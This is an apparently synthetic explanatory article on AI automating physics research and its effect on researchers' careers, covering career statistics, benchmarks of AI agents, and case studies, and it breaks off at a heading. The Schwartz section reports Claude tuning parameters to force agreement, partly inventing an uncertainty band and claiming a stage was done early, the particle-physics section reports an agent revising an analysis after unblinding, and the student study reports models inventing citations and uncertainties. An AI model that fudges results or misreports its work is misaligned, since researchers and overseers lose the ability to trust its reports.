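# Will AI automate scientific research, and what would that mean for the careers of physicists and other researchers?

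## How do researchers work and build careers?

Scientific research means finding out things that nobody yet knows and persuading other specialists that the findings are right. Physics projects range from two people at a blackboard to experiments with thousands of members. Early-career researchers (doctoral students and scientists in the first years after their doctorate) do much of the daily work. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do or speed up many research tasks, including calculation, programming and drafting papers. Whether research remains a career for people depends on how good these systems become, how science divides its work, and who funds research.

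### One project from start to finish

Suppose an astrophysics group wants to know how far away the faint galaxies in a large sky survey are. The accurate method is to spread a galaxy's light into a spectrum and measure how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the wavelengths, but this takes too much telescope time to do for every galaxy in the survey. A faster method uses only the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters. The group might therefore study how well a computer program can estimate distances from the colours alone.

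The professor usually chooses the question, often years earlier in a grant proposal that now pays the student's stipend. Most open questions are dull or unlikely to be answered with the available data. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, and people acquire it slowly, mainly by seeing some of their own projects fail. A new student often gets a starter project, a modest first problem meant mainly to teach. Here, that might mean repeating a published distance estimate on a new set of images.

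The student then reads the earlier papers, while a postdoc (a researcher in a fixed-term job after the doctorate) points out which ones matter and which ones researchers no longer believe.

Next, the group has to turn a loose question into a calculation. The student, postdoc and professor decide which galaxies to use, how to measure the error and how small an error would be useful. They might plan to train the program on 200,000 galaxies with known spectra, hold back another 20,000, and report the typical error on those. The problem is now well-posed, meaning it is stated precisely enough to have a single answer that somebody else can check. In an experimental group, the same step produces the design of an apparatus.

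The student does most of the research work, which takes months. They clean the data, write the code, find the bugs and run everything again. In a laboratory, engineers and technicians share this work, and a theorist's student may spend that time on algebra.

Checking is harder to assign. In this example, galaxies with spectra tend to be brighter than those without, so a program can do very well on the 20,000 held-back galaxies and badly on the faint ones it was built for. The student runs the tests, but the postdoc or professor is often the one who suspects where the problem is, having seen it before. Sometimes a check makes the whole group rethink the question.

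The student usually writes the first draft of the paper. The professor rewrites the introduction and decides how much to claim. A journal editor then sends the manuscript to outside specialists, typically postdocs and professors who do this without pay, and they recommend changes, acceptance or rejection.

Practices vary by field. Large particle-physics collaborations, for example, review their own papers internally before submitting them to a journal. But the division of labour is fairly similar across fields. Senior researchers spend more of their effort choosing the question and judging the result. Junior researchers spend most of theirs on the work in between, where the problems are most clearly defined and where they also develop the judgement they will need later.

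### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting one word fragment at a time, and on its own it produces only text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then on conversations and problems with checkable answers, until the likely continuation of a question is a useful reply.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code runner, a file system and web search, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The software that connects them is called the harness. In the galaxy project, the student would type in the task, the model would write a short program, and the harness would run it. If the program crashed, the harness would add the error message to the model's input, and the model would write a corrected version. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before a person looks at the result. The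 same model can perform quite differently in two harnesses, because its performance depends heavily on which tools the harness offers and how it manages a long job.

Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so near the top that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Known answers are much easier to supply for the middle of a research project than for the choice of a question, so benchmarks tend to cover some stages of research better than others.

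Automation, augmentation and job loss are easy to confuse. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at a task they still do. A job consists of many tasks, so automating one doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. If an agent writes all the code for the galaxy project, it has automated the coding, but the student still has to choose the sample, worry about the faint galaxies and defend the paper. The professor might use the months saved to start a second project with the same student, or might decide to take one fewer student next year. The technology doesn't determine which of these happens. Research jobs can also disappear without any automation, when a grant runs out.

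### The ladder from doctorate to permanent post

In the United States, a physics doctorate typically takes five to seven years, according to *Career Paths for Physicists*, a fact sheet from Sigma Pi Sigma, the US physics honour society. Nearly all doctoral students (98%) have financial support from teaching, research assistantships or fellowships, but the median stipend for a teaching assistant in a physics PhD programme was only about $28,000.

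Anyone who wants to become a professor does a postdoc next. A careers talk by the American Physical Society (2024) describes this as a period of research under a mentor, on a contract of one to three years. Many people do more than one. Only some then get a tenure-track job, a university post that can become permanent after a review, usually about six years in. Adding up the stages, a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 would reach that review around 2040, and any forecast of what AI will be able to do by then is uncertain.

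Most of what is known about how many people climb this ladder comes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physics societies that surveys US departments every year and writes to their new graduates the following winter. *Careers by the numbers* (Fitzgerald, 2024) draws on those surveys for the classes of 2021 and 2022, the latest for which AIP's breakdown by sector was available. The two classes averaged 1,900 physics PhDs each, and 14% of those graduates left the United States. Among those who stayed, 55% took a postdoc or another temporary job and 43% took what AIP calls a potentially permanent position, according to Sigma Pi Sigma's summary of the same surveys.

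Of the postdocs, 72% were at universities and 24% in government, which includes the national laboratories, while 73% of the people in potentially permanent positions were in the private sector and only 15% in academia. Of all the new PhDs who stayed, 46% worked in academia that first winter, 34% in the private sector and 16% in government. Multiplying the shares shows that only about 6% had gone straight from the doctorate into a potentially permanent academic job.

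Recent graduates are more likely to go abroad than earlier ones. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29% of non-citizens and almost 12% of US citizens in the class of 2024–25 had left by the following winter. *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026) describes falling enrolments in physics PhD programmes.

US institutions awarded 1,945 physics PhDs in 2023–24, by AIP's count. Physics departments hired 611 new faculty members that academic year, according to AIP's *The State of the Academic Workforce in Physics and Astronomy, 2000-2024* (2025). The ratio, 31%, overstates the chance that a PhD graduate will eventually get a permanent university post, because some of the 611 took posts off the tenure track, others already had a faculty job elsewhere, and hiring that year was a third higher than two years before. Departures are a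 useful cross-check, since the total number of faculty (about 10,160 in physics departments) has been stable, which leaves room for newcomers only when someone leaves. There were 425 departures in 2022–23. About half were retirements, and the rest included people who had moved to another employer.

The departures equal about 22% of a year's new PhDs, and the retirements alone equal about 11%. None of these numbers comes from tracking one class of students through to the end, so the true rate is uncertain, but somewhere between 10% and 30% seems a reasonable guess.

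### Most physicists already worked elsewhere

Becoming a professor was not the usual outcome of a physics doctorate even before ChatGPT was released in 2022. A 2017 careers poster by Sigma Pi Sigma shows that 10 to 14 years after the PhD, 45% of physicists worked in the private sector, 43% in academia, 6% in government and 6% elsewhere.

A 2020 article in Physics Today, AIP's magazine, described four decades in which the share of new PhDs taking postdocs rose as the share taking potentially permanent jobs fell, and vice versa. Postdocs were the more common first job for most of the two decades before 2018, when potentially permanent jobs overtook them. Given these earlier swings, a shift of a few percentage points is not enough on its own to show an effect of AI.

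Physicists who leave academia often leave physics too. Among physics PhDs from the classes of 2021 and 2022 with potentially permanent positions, 63% worked in other fields. For the classes of 2016 to 2020, the American Physical Society's talk reports that 19% of those in such positions worked in physics, 17% in computer software or hardware, 15% in engineering and 13% in data science, with the rest in teaching, business and other work. Money is one attraction. Sigma Pi Sigma's fact sheet puts the median salary at $125,000 for new PhDs in potentially permanent private-sector jobs and $66,000 for those in academic ones.

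These markets shift for ordinary reasons. In *Why a physics degree is so valuable in today’s uncertain job market*, Chen quotes Gabi Steinbach, who advises young researchers at the University of Maryland, on the boom of about five years earlier, when new physics PhDs could easily get well-paid data-science jobs without experience. Universities then set up their own data-science programmes, the graduates competed with physicists, and the boom subsided.

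The first job outside the postdoc system matters more than many students expect. AIP (2018) looked at physicists ten years after their PhDs and found that they rarely moved between broad sectors after that job. Susan White, who led the study, said the data could not show why.

Comparable numbers from other countries are harder to find. *Careers and Employment*, a guide from the Canadian Association of Physicists, describes a similar spread of careers across academic research and industry, but the description is too general to compare rates.

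### What new graduates use AI for

AIP first asked about AI in its survey of the class of 2023–24, which reached graduates in early 2025. Mulvey (2025) reports in *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* that 40% of new PhDs routinely used AI tools in their work, compared with 23% of bachelor's graduates who had entered the workforce. Among the PhDs, postdocs and those in potentially permanent jobs used the tools at about the same rate. Among the bachelor's graduates, use was higher in science and engineering jobs (33%) than in other jobs (18%). The samples were small, with 263 PhDs and 439 bachelor's graduates, so the PhD figure could easily be off by five or six points.

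Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work for coding, repetitive tasks* (2025) reports that the most common use of AI among both bachelor's and PhD graduates was writing, debugging or optimising code. Automating repetitive tasks and learning new or complex concepts also ranked high. PhDs were more likely than bachelor's graduates to use AI for hard mathematical problems and for developing machine-learning models. In the galaxy project, most of these uses would fall in the middle stages, though some graduates also used AI to generate ideas, hypotheses or research questions.

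Many of the physicists counted in the 40% build AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many hand their work to a language model. Among the AI users in potentially permanent jobs, nearly half used the tools to develop machine-learning models, according to APS News (2025), the American Physical Society's newspaper. Chen, citing the same survey, reports that nearly one in five employed new PhDs have jobs that involve AI development. One of Mulvey's respondents builds camera-based detection models for self-driving cars. Another, a postdoc, develops large AI models to estimate distances to galaxies and has worked on making their results trustworthy.

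A newer figure covers bachelor's graduates only. Of those newly employed from the classes of 2023–24 and 2024–25 combined, 44% reported using AI tools in their jobs, according to *Smaller share of physics grads enter workforce* (Feder, 2026). That is nearly double the earlier 23%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer description drops the word "routinely" and both figures include the class of 2023–24. If the question had stayed the same and the two classes were of equal size, about 65% of the 2024–25 graduates would have to be users to bring the average up to 44%. A jump that large in a single year is possible, given how fast the tools improved, but some of it probably comes from counting occasional users.

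## How well does AI do the calculations of physics and mathematics?

AI agents can now do nearly all the well-posed calculations that theoretical physicists have given them, including ones that would take a world expert about a day. The most direct evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five agents on 50 unpublished research problems. The best agent solved 49 of them, for under $3 each.

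### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas. Each problem had to relate to current research, have an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess, and have no published solution. Some contributors sent in unpublished results from their notes. More often they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The contributor could then modify existing code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it. Supervisors often use such exercises as starter projects.

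The team told contributors to publish any important result instead of donating it, so the collection contains no famous open problems. They also kept problems that agents found easy, because they wanted a fair sample of difficult everyday work. The topics range from quantum field theory and black holes to fluid flow and competing microbes, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of them.

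Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas awkward to grade automatically. The team therefore supplied a value for every quantity and graded the resulting numbers. Each agent could search the web and run code on the realistic track, but could only run code on the isolated track. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) | Cost per problem, with web search |
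|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 | $1.80 (flat-rate plan) |

Each agent ran only once per track, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. With 50 problems, a score of 49 could reflect a true success rate of about 90% or higher. Most of the differences between the two tracks are too small to mean much. GLM 5.3 did worse with web search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of four linked problems.

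Web search made surprisingly little difference, given that many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. One problem uses notation that a person couldn't understand without looking up a 2016 paper, yet Astra and Opus 5.5 solved it without web search. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

The team at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but the expert contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. This kind of rechecking slightly favours the agent, because experts have less reason to recheck a solution when the agent's answer matches it.

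No agent solved a problem that involved finding the differential equation (an equation relating a quantity to its own rate of change) behind a plotted curve. The equation could have at most five terms, with round-number coefficients. The contributor's solution used fractional derivatives, an unusual generalisation of the ordinary rate of change, and a term that depended on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues concede that this might look unfair, but point out that physicists with imprecise data sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions. Astra seems to have stopped early, producing about 3,000 word fragments of output against an average of 18,000. In a separate chat, it guessed the unusual features but didn't search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

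### One problem, step by step

One of the 50 problems is to calculate the "Page time" of a particular black hole. A black hole slowly gives off radiation, which becomes more and more entangled with the hole, meaning that neither can be fully described without the other. Physicists measure this entanglement by an entropy. If the process destroys no information, the entropy must eventually stop rising. The moment it does is called the Page time, after the physicist Don Page.

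Calculating the entropy directly is very hard, but in some models physicists can get it from geometry. They place the black hole on a thin sheet, called a brane, inside a space with one extra dimension. The entropy is then proportional to the area of the smallest surface of a certain type in the larger space. There are two candidate surfaces. One passes through the black hole's horizon to the other side, and its area grows with time because the space behind the horizon stretches. The other ends on the brane, and its area stays the same. The surface through the horizon is smaller at first, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, which happens at the Page time.

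The prompt explains none of this. It gives the angle of the branes and the temperature in two terse sentences, so a physicist would probably begin by finding an earlier paper that solved a very similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime. The next step is to adapt the equations to four dimensions. This is straightforward but easy to get wrong, a bit like replacing the formula for a sphere's area with the one for a circle's circumference.

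Nobody can solve the adapted equations by hand, so the physicist has to write a program. Ordinary numerical methods fail at the ends of the surface because some terms become infinite there. The usual remedy is to work out an approximate formula near each end and start the program a small distance away. In the "shooting" method, the program starts with a guess for how the surface leaves one end, solves the equations to the far end, measures the error there and repeats the process with a better guess. Once the program has found both surfaces, the physicist compares their areas and finds the time at which they are equal.

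Suvrat Raju, a project coordinator who co-wrote the earlier paper, took about a day to do this by adapting the original calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents existed, the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days.

Astra and Opus 5.5 got the answer right both with and without web search. The other three agents failed both times. With web search, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the earlier paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of shortest lines, which would have been right in three-dimensional spacetime, but this problem needed areas. An expert could have caught either mistake quickly, but a student new to the subject might well have missed it.

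### Why other benchmarks suggested weakness

Other published work had given a much worse impression. Lu, Jin and colleagues argued in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) that language models lacked physical intuition and that better prompting alone would not fix this, and they kept that view in a March 2026 revision. Even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored only 32% on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-style challenges by physicists. Yet Chandra and colleagues judged their own problems to be harder, on average, than CritPt's.

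Much of the explanation lay in the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-graded six physics benchmarks with a team of physicists, mostly from Yale University. For four of them, they collected 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong. Physics doctoral students then decided whether the fault lay with the model, the grading, or the question or its official answer.

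The reviewers blamed the model in only 12 of the 250 cases (5%). In 95 cases (38%), the grader had rejected a correct answer. In one example, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal. The other 143 cases (57%) had a faulty question or official answer. One question required an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or speed. In another, the official answer was −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative.

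In 95% of the apparent errors, the question or its official answer was defective. The reviewers counted these cases as faulty questions whatever the model had replied, so the model's answers were not necessarily right.

Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on the labels for 56, which a third review settled. In most of the disagreements, both reviewers blamed the test and differed only about which part of it was at fault. In 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%.

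Specialists reviewed the questions in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter) regardless of how the model had done on them, and repaired faulty ones where they could. For the other four benchmarks, the team dropped the faulty questions. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average score per attempt before and after these changes.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions kept | Score after |
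|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

Dropping questions makes some of these gains look bigger than they are. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test written by experts, the team looked for faults only in questions that the model had failed, then dropped 86 of them. The model answered about 96 questions correctly per attempt before the correction and 91 after it, so nearly all of the rise from 47% to 79% comes from the smaller total. Ansari and colleagues say that the model had solved many of the dropped questions, but the corrected score can't show how many.

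CMT-Benchmark is better evidence. The specialists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, so the score rose on almost the same set.

The results on CritPt are less clear. Its official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one specialist per question and AI tools allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against those answers on 56 of the challenges, before anyone had repaired a question. Most of the increase from 32% therefore seems to come from the grading, but outsiders can't confirm this because only the total of the original results is public. Anthropic made its own corrected version of CritPt, on which its Fable 5.1 model scored 88%.

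The remaining mistakes resemble those in the Page time problem. In one question, the model took a minus sign from a published paper about a related quantity, where the sign was correct, and used it where it didn't apply. In another, it found the three numbers it needed but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. I expect a careful human checker would catch many such errors, though checking takes time that the agent was meant to save.

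### From exercises to open problems

Mathematicians have also found that agents can do most of their exercises. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. They accepted a question only if at most three of five current models could answer it. In May, the best model solved 44 in a single attempt. In late September, two newer models solved 91 each, although they could search the web and run code, which the models in May could not. Only one question has gone unsolved in every round.

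Here too, the comparison exposed human errors, and contributors corrected four of their answers during the later rounds, changing three to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limit as a test of the best models.

A calculation in particle physics comes closer to real research because nobody knew the answer, although specialists had already published the method. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to work out how likely colliding particles are to produce a given outcome. They calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections called loops. Each extra loop takes far more work, so most calculations stop at two or three. In planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods, Lance Dixon of Stanford University and his collaborators took the six-particle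 amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in this field, challenged AI companies to solve some of its outstanding problems. He wanted a task that was hard because of the amount of computation, since nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic had told him that they had the nine-loop result.

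张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, describes the run for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Fable 5.1 worked for several days from a single prompt, and the physicists asked only for a progress report every few hours. It used a method that Dixon and others had developed, applying physical rules to eliminate candidate functions until only the right one remained. It did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Dixon then verified the result. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

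Von Hippel describes the method as a clear but difficult recipe in *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons. He had expected that anyone without a very large computer would need a new technique, but he was wrong. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel for his guest post, and he hasn't seen the logs of the run, but the model is public, so other physicists can try similar problems.

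Several mathematical results of 2026 went further, because there was no recipe to follow:

- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials. It held that if such a map never flattens space at any point, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample from work with Anthropic's Fable model showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
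- **Percolation.** Physicists model a porous material as a grid whose links are open at random. Above a critical density of open links, an endless connected cluster appears. AI agents proved that there is no such cluster exactly at the critical density, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. The proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** These equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September, OpenAI released a proof that it can, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. 4gravitons puts the cost at $15 million, thousands of times that of the nine-loop calculation.

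These results show that agents can do more than repeat variations on published exercises. Chandra and colleagues report that, in some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

Progress on open problems in physics has been slower. As of October 2026, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working autonomously. Ansari and colleagues tried several open physics problems with the kind of harness that had worked on mathematical conjectures, but fully solved none of them.

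### Someone else had stated the problem

Part of the difference may be that mathematicians often state their open problems precisely. The percolation and Navier–Stokes problems both came from physics, but mathematicians had already spelled out what a proof would have to establish. Chandra and colleagues point out that in theoretical physics, a researcher first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation. In their 50 problems, those steps are already done, and they add that current agents have poor taste in choosing new problems.

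The tests also favour work with a single checkable answer. Calculations of this kind are common in quantum field theory but rare in some other fields. None of the 50 problems involved building or running an experiment.

In the galaxy project, an agent might calculate the typical error on the held-back galaxies perfectly. Its score would be the same even if nobody had noticed that those galaxies were brighter than the ones the group wanted to study.

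## Can AI carry out a whole research project?

AI agents can take some research projects from a short prompt to a finished draft without human help. So far, most of these projects have followed established methods, and a person has still chosen the topic. When experts check the drafts closely, they sometimes find errors that make the main result wrong.

### How theorists use agents now

Leading theorists mostly use agents for parts of a project. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. He uses them for some calculations and to search the literature, and says physicists increasingly use AI for calculations that used to be too long.

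Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin runs AI agents 24 hours a day. He wrote one of the faulty official answers to Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, and he now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers to check each day. It comments on nearly every one, though some of the comments may not point to real errors. OpenAI gives Karch a high-tier subscription for free, so he probably uses AI more than most physicists do.

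*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three grades of autonomy. A "supervised research assistant" does substantial work while a person guides it and checks the results. An "autonomous scientific assistant" applies established methods by itself to complex but predictable tasks, such as running simulations or comparing a family of theories with experimental limits. "Autonomous scientists" would work on open research problems, alone or in groups, and at the extreme would generate and test their own hypotheses.

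The white paper comes from particle theorists who want a larger role in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, so they have a reason to stress what AI could do. But they claim only that current and near-term AI can handle many tasks of the second grade. They write that the third grade will need a lot of experimentation.

The grades describe how a researcher works with an AI more than the type of model. The same agent can be a supervised assistant for a professor who checks every line of its work and an autonomous one for a professor who doesn't.

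### Seven first-year students

Students in a class at the University of Arizona did more of the work themselves. In autumn 2025, seven first-year doctoral students took a course on galaxies in which each had to find an unanswered question and use language models to help answer it within the semester. Five were specialising in other areas of astronomy. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a draft paper with results new and accurate enough to submit to a journal.

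All seven finished a draft that contained new data analysis or simulations, but none of the drafts was ready to submit. About half of the students thought the models saved them time. Most had spent only 5 to 10 hours using them.

The models helped most at the start, when students needed to find the important papers and narrow a broad topic to a question they could answer. They were also good at small pieces of code. One student uploaded a plot of a triple star system's energy over time, and ChatGPT correctly worked out that an equation in the student's program was wrong.

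About 20% of the time, however, the models returned false citations, links or summaries of papers. They struggled to download data from astronomical archives. When a student asked for the uncertainties on some published measurements, the model often made them up by taking 10% of each value. In one simulation, the models combined numbers from two papers and produced a physically impossible gravitational field. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could find the fault, and the student eventually traced it by hand.

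No comparison class worked without language models, so the drafts might have been just as good, or better, without them. The students also used models that are now old, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, mostly in chats. Newer agents would probably have much less trouble with code and archives.

The students also had difficulty because the models made simplifying assumptions without explaining them. A newcomer to the subject couldn't easily tell whether those assumptions were reasonable, though an expert would be better able to judge them.

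### Two weeks with an expert

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, did a similar experiment in December 2025, but on a problem in his own speciality. He wanted to know whether he could guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation to a publishable paper using only text prompts. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. The company benefits from such stories, although this one describes its model's failures at length.

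Schwartz chose the sort of problem he would give a second-year doctoral student, with a clear goal and methods he knew well enough to check every step. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe the spray's shape with a number called the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur. At one value the prediction has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations stop working. The project was to correct the prediction there.

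He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed badly. He then supervised Claude under strict rules. He could give it only text instructions, and he could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. But he could pass on calculations by GPT and Gemini if they too had worked only from text prompts.

Three models drafted plans, and Schwartz had them merge these into a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks in a harness and wrote a summary after each one so that it could look up earlier results. The first pass took about two and a half hours, with some interruptions. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

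By the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched what Schwartz expected. When he read it carefully, he found several kinds of error:

- Claude had adjusted parameters to make the theory agree with the simulation when it should have looked for the mistake that made them disagree.
- The plot of the final result had an uncertainty band that was partly invented. Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve.
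- Some documents that supposedly verified the formulas contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.
- The central formula was wrong. It splits the prediction into simpler pieces that can be calculated separately, and everything else in the paper depended on it. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without changing it.

Schwartz didn't notice the last error at first, because the formula looked natural. He spent hours confirming what was wrong, but needed only a couple of sentences to tell Claude which piece to derive again. Claude then corrected the formula and recalculated everything that followed from it.

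This pattern repeated throughout the project. Claude didn't identify which checks to do, but once Schwartz named a standard one, Claude did it in about five minutes. He thought a student who had to learn the check first might need two weeks. He also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations, which helped, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

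The project took two weeks, over 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (word fragments). Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student, presumably because much of the time would have gone into teaching. By those estimates, he worked about six to eleven times faster with AI than he would have alone. Nobody has tested the estimates, and a professor guessing how long a finished calculation would otherwise have taken could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

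The finished paper came out on 5 January 2026 and contains a new theorem. Other researchers have begun a follow-up comparison with experimental data. In the acknowledgements, Schwartz credits Claude with doing all the calculations and preparing the manuscript, and takes full responsibility for the content.

Without an expert, the AI would still have produced a paper that looked finished after three days, but its main formula would have been wrong. Journal reviewers might have caught the error, but they usually spend much less time on a paper than Schwartz did, and even he missed it on a first reading.

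Duraisamy (2026), in *The final few feet*, called Schwartz's account the clearest yet of how AI models can affect theoretical science, and argued that people were paying too little attention to how the physicist and the model interacted. Schwartz's short corrections to Claude contained a lot of physics. At a panel described in Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Schwartz and other researchers spoke of speedups of up to ten times, with experts still supervising closely.

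Models have improved much since then. Working from single prompts, the best of Chandra and colleagues' agents made almost no errors in 50 calculations. A current agent might well get the Sudakov shoulder right on its own. But the team could check those 50 results against known answers, which a new calculation doesn't have. By March 2026 Schwartz was using language models for all of his research and running four or five projects at once, but most of the ambitious ones failed.

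### Particle physics with one human checkpoint

Experimental particle physicists have gone further in removing people from the middle of a project. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents public data from three detectors at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. ALEPH and DELPHI recorded collisions of electrons and positrons in the 1990s, while CMS records collisions of protons at the Large Hadron Collider. The main results came from five measurements with ALEPH data and one with CMS data, all made by agents using Claude Opus 4.8.

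A measurement of this kind typically takes years, and often most of a doctoral student's or postdoc's time. Each agent run took about 10 hours on a $200-a-month subscription. The agents planned the measurement, chose which collisions to keep, estimated how many of them came from unrelated processes, worked out the uncertainties, calculated the result and wrote a full report.

Other agents reviewed the work in progress, much as a large collaboration reviews its own papers. One was given only the original prompt and the work under review, so that it would judge the physics as an outsider would. Another ran automatic tests for impossible values, such as a negative number of collisions. The work could continue only after an arbiter agent decided that no serious problems remained.

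Particle physicists usually develop their method without looking at the data that contain the answer, because otherwise they might adjust the method until they got the answer they wanted. The agents first used simulated data and then a random 10% of the real data. The system then stopped before the "unblinding", the measurement with the full data, so that a physicist could approve it, ask for changes or end the analysis.

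Before the agents started, the physicists had also chosen the measurements and written instructions on how an analysis proceeds and what the field's conventions are, roughly what a research group would teach a new student. Even a short prompt needed a specialist to write it. In one, they specified the algorithm to use, the quantities to plot and the type of correction to apply, and noted that nobody had made this measurement in electron–positron collisions before.

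Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values. Eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (a measure of how quickly this particle decays), was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents hadn't fully corrected for collisions that their selection missed.

Agreement means less when the uncertainty is large. In the CMS measurement, the agents found that Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles at 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted rate, while the published CMS value is 1.01 ± 0.41. The agents' result is compatible with the theory, but also with no such decays at all. Much of the extra uncertainty arises because the public data include only part of what CMS recorded.

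The first result after unblinding had been 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had assigned an arbitrary uncertainty to one of the background processes, replaced it with a direct measurement, and got a new result of 1.20. The change was sensible, and small compared with the uncertainty. But the agent made it after seeing the answer, and it moved the result closer to the expected value, which is what blinding is meant to prevent. Moreno and colleagues single this out as something a human reviewer should check.

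The automated reviewers did catch real mistakes. In one draft, they blocked the claim that the data ruled out several standard simulations, a claim that relied on an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties. The agents' most typical weakness was describing a problem correctly in the report and then not fixing it.

The measurement that had never been made in electron–positron collisions is of the Lund jet plane, a map of the angles and energies at which particles split off inside a narrow spray. Moreno and colleagues believe it is the first new particle-physics measurement that an AI agent has produced autonomously. Since there is no earlier result to compare it with, they present it only as a candidate for other physicists to verify. They examined two of the analyses more closely than the rest, and didn't hold every analysis to the standard of their own publications.

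They also ran the Higgs measurement once with each of two other models. One got a negative rate, although the uncertainty was large enough to include the predicted value. Without repeated runs, nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from the models rather than chance.

These projects fit the second of Fleming and colleagues' grades fairly well, because the agents worked alone but on tasks that the field already had a method for.

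### Who discovered the enzyme?

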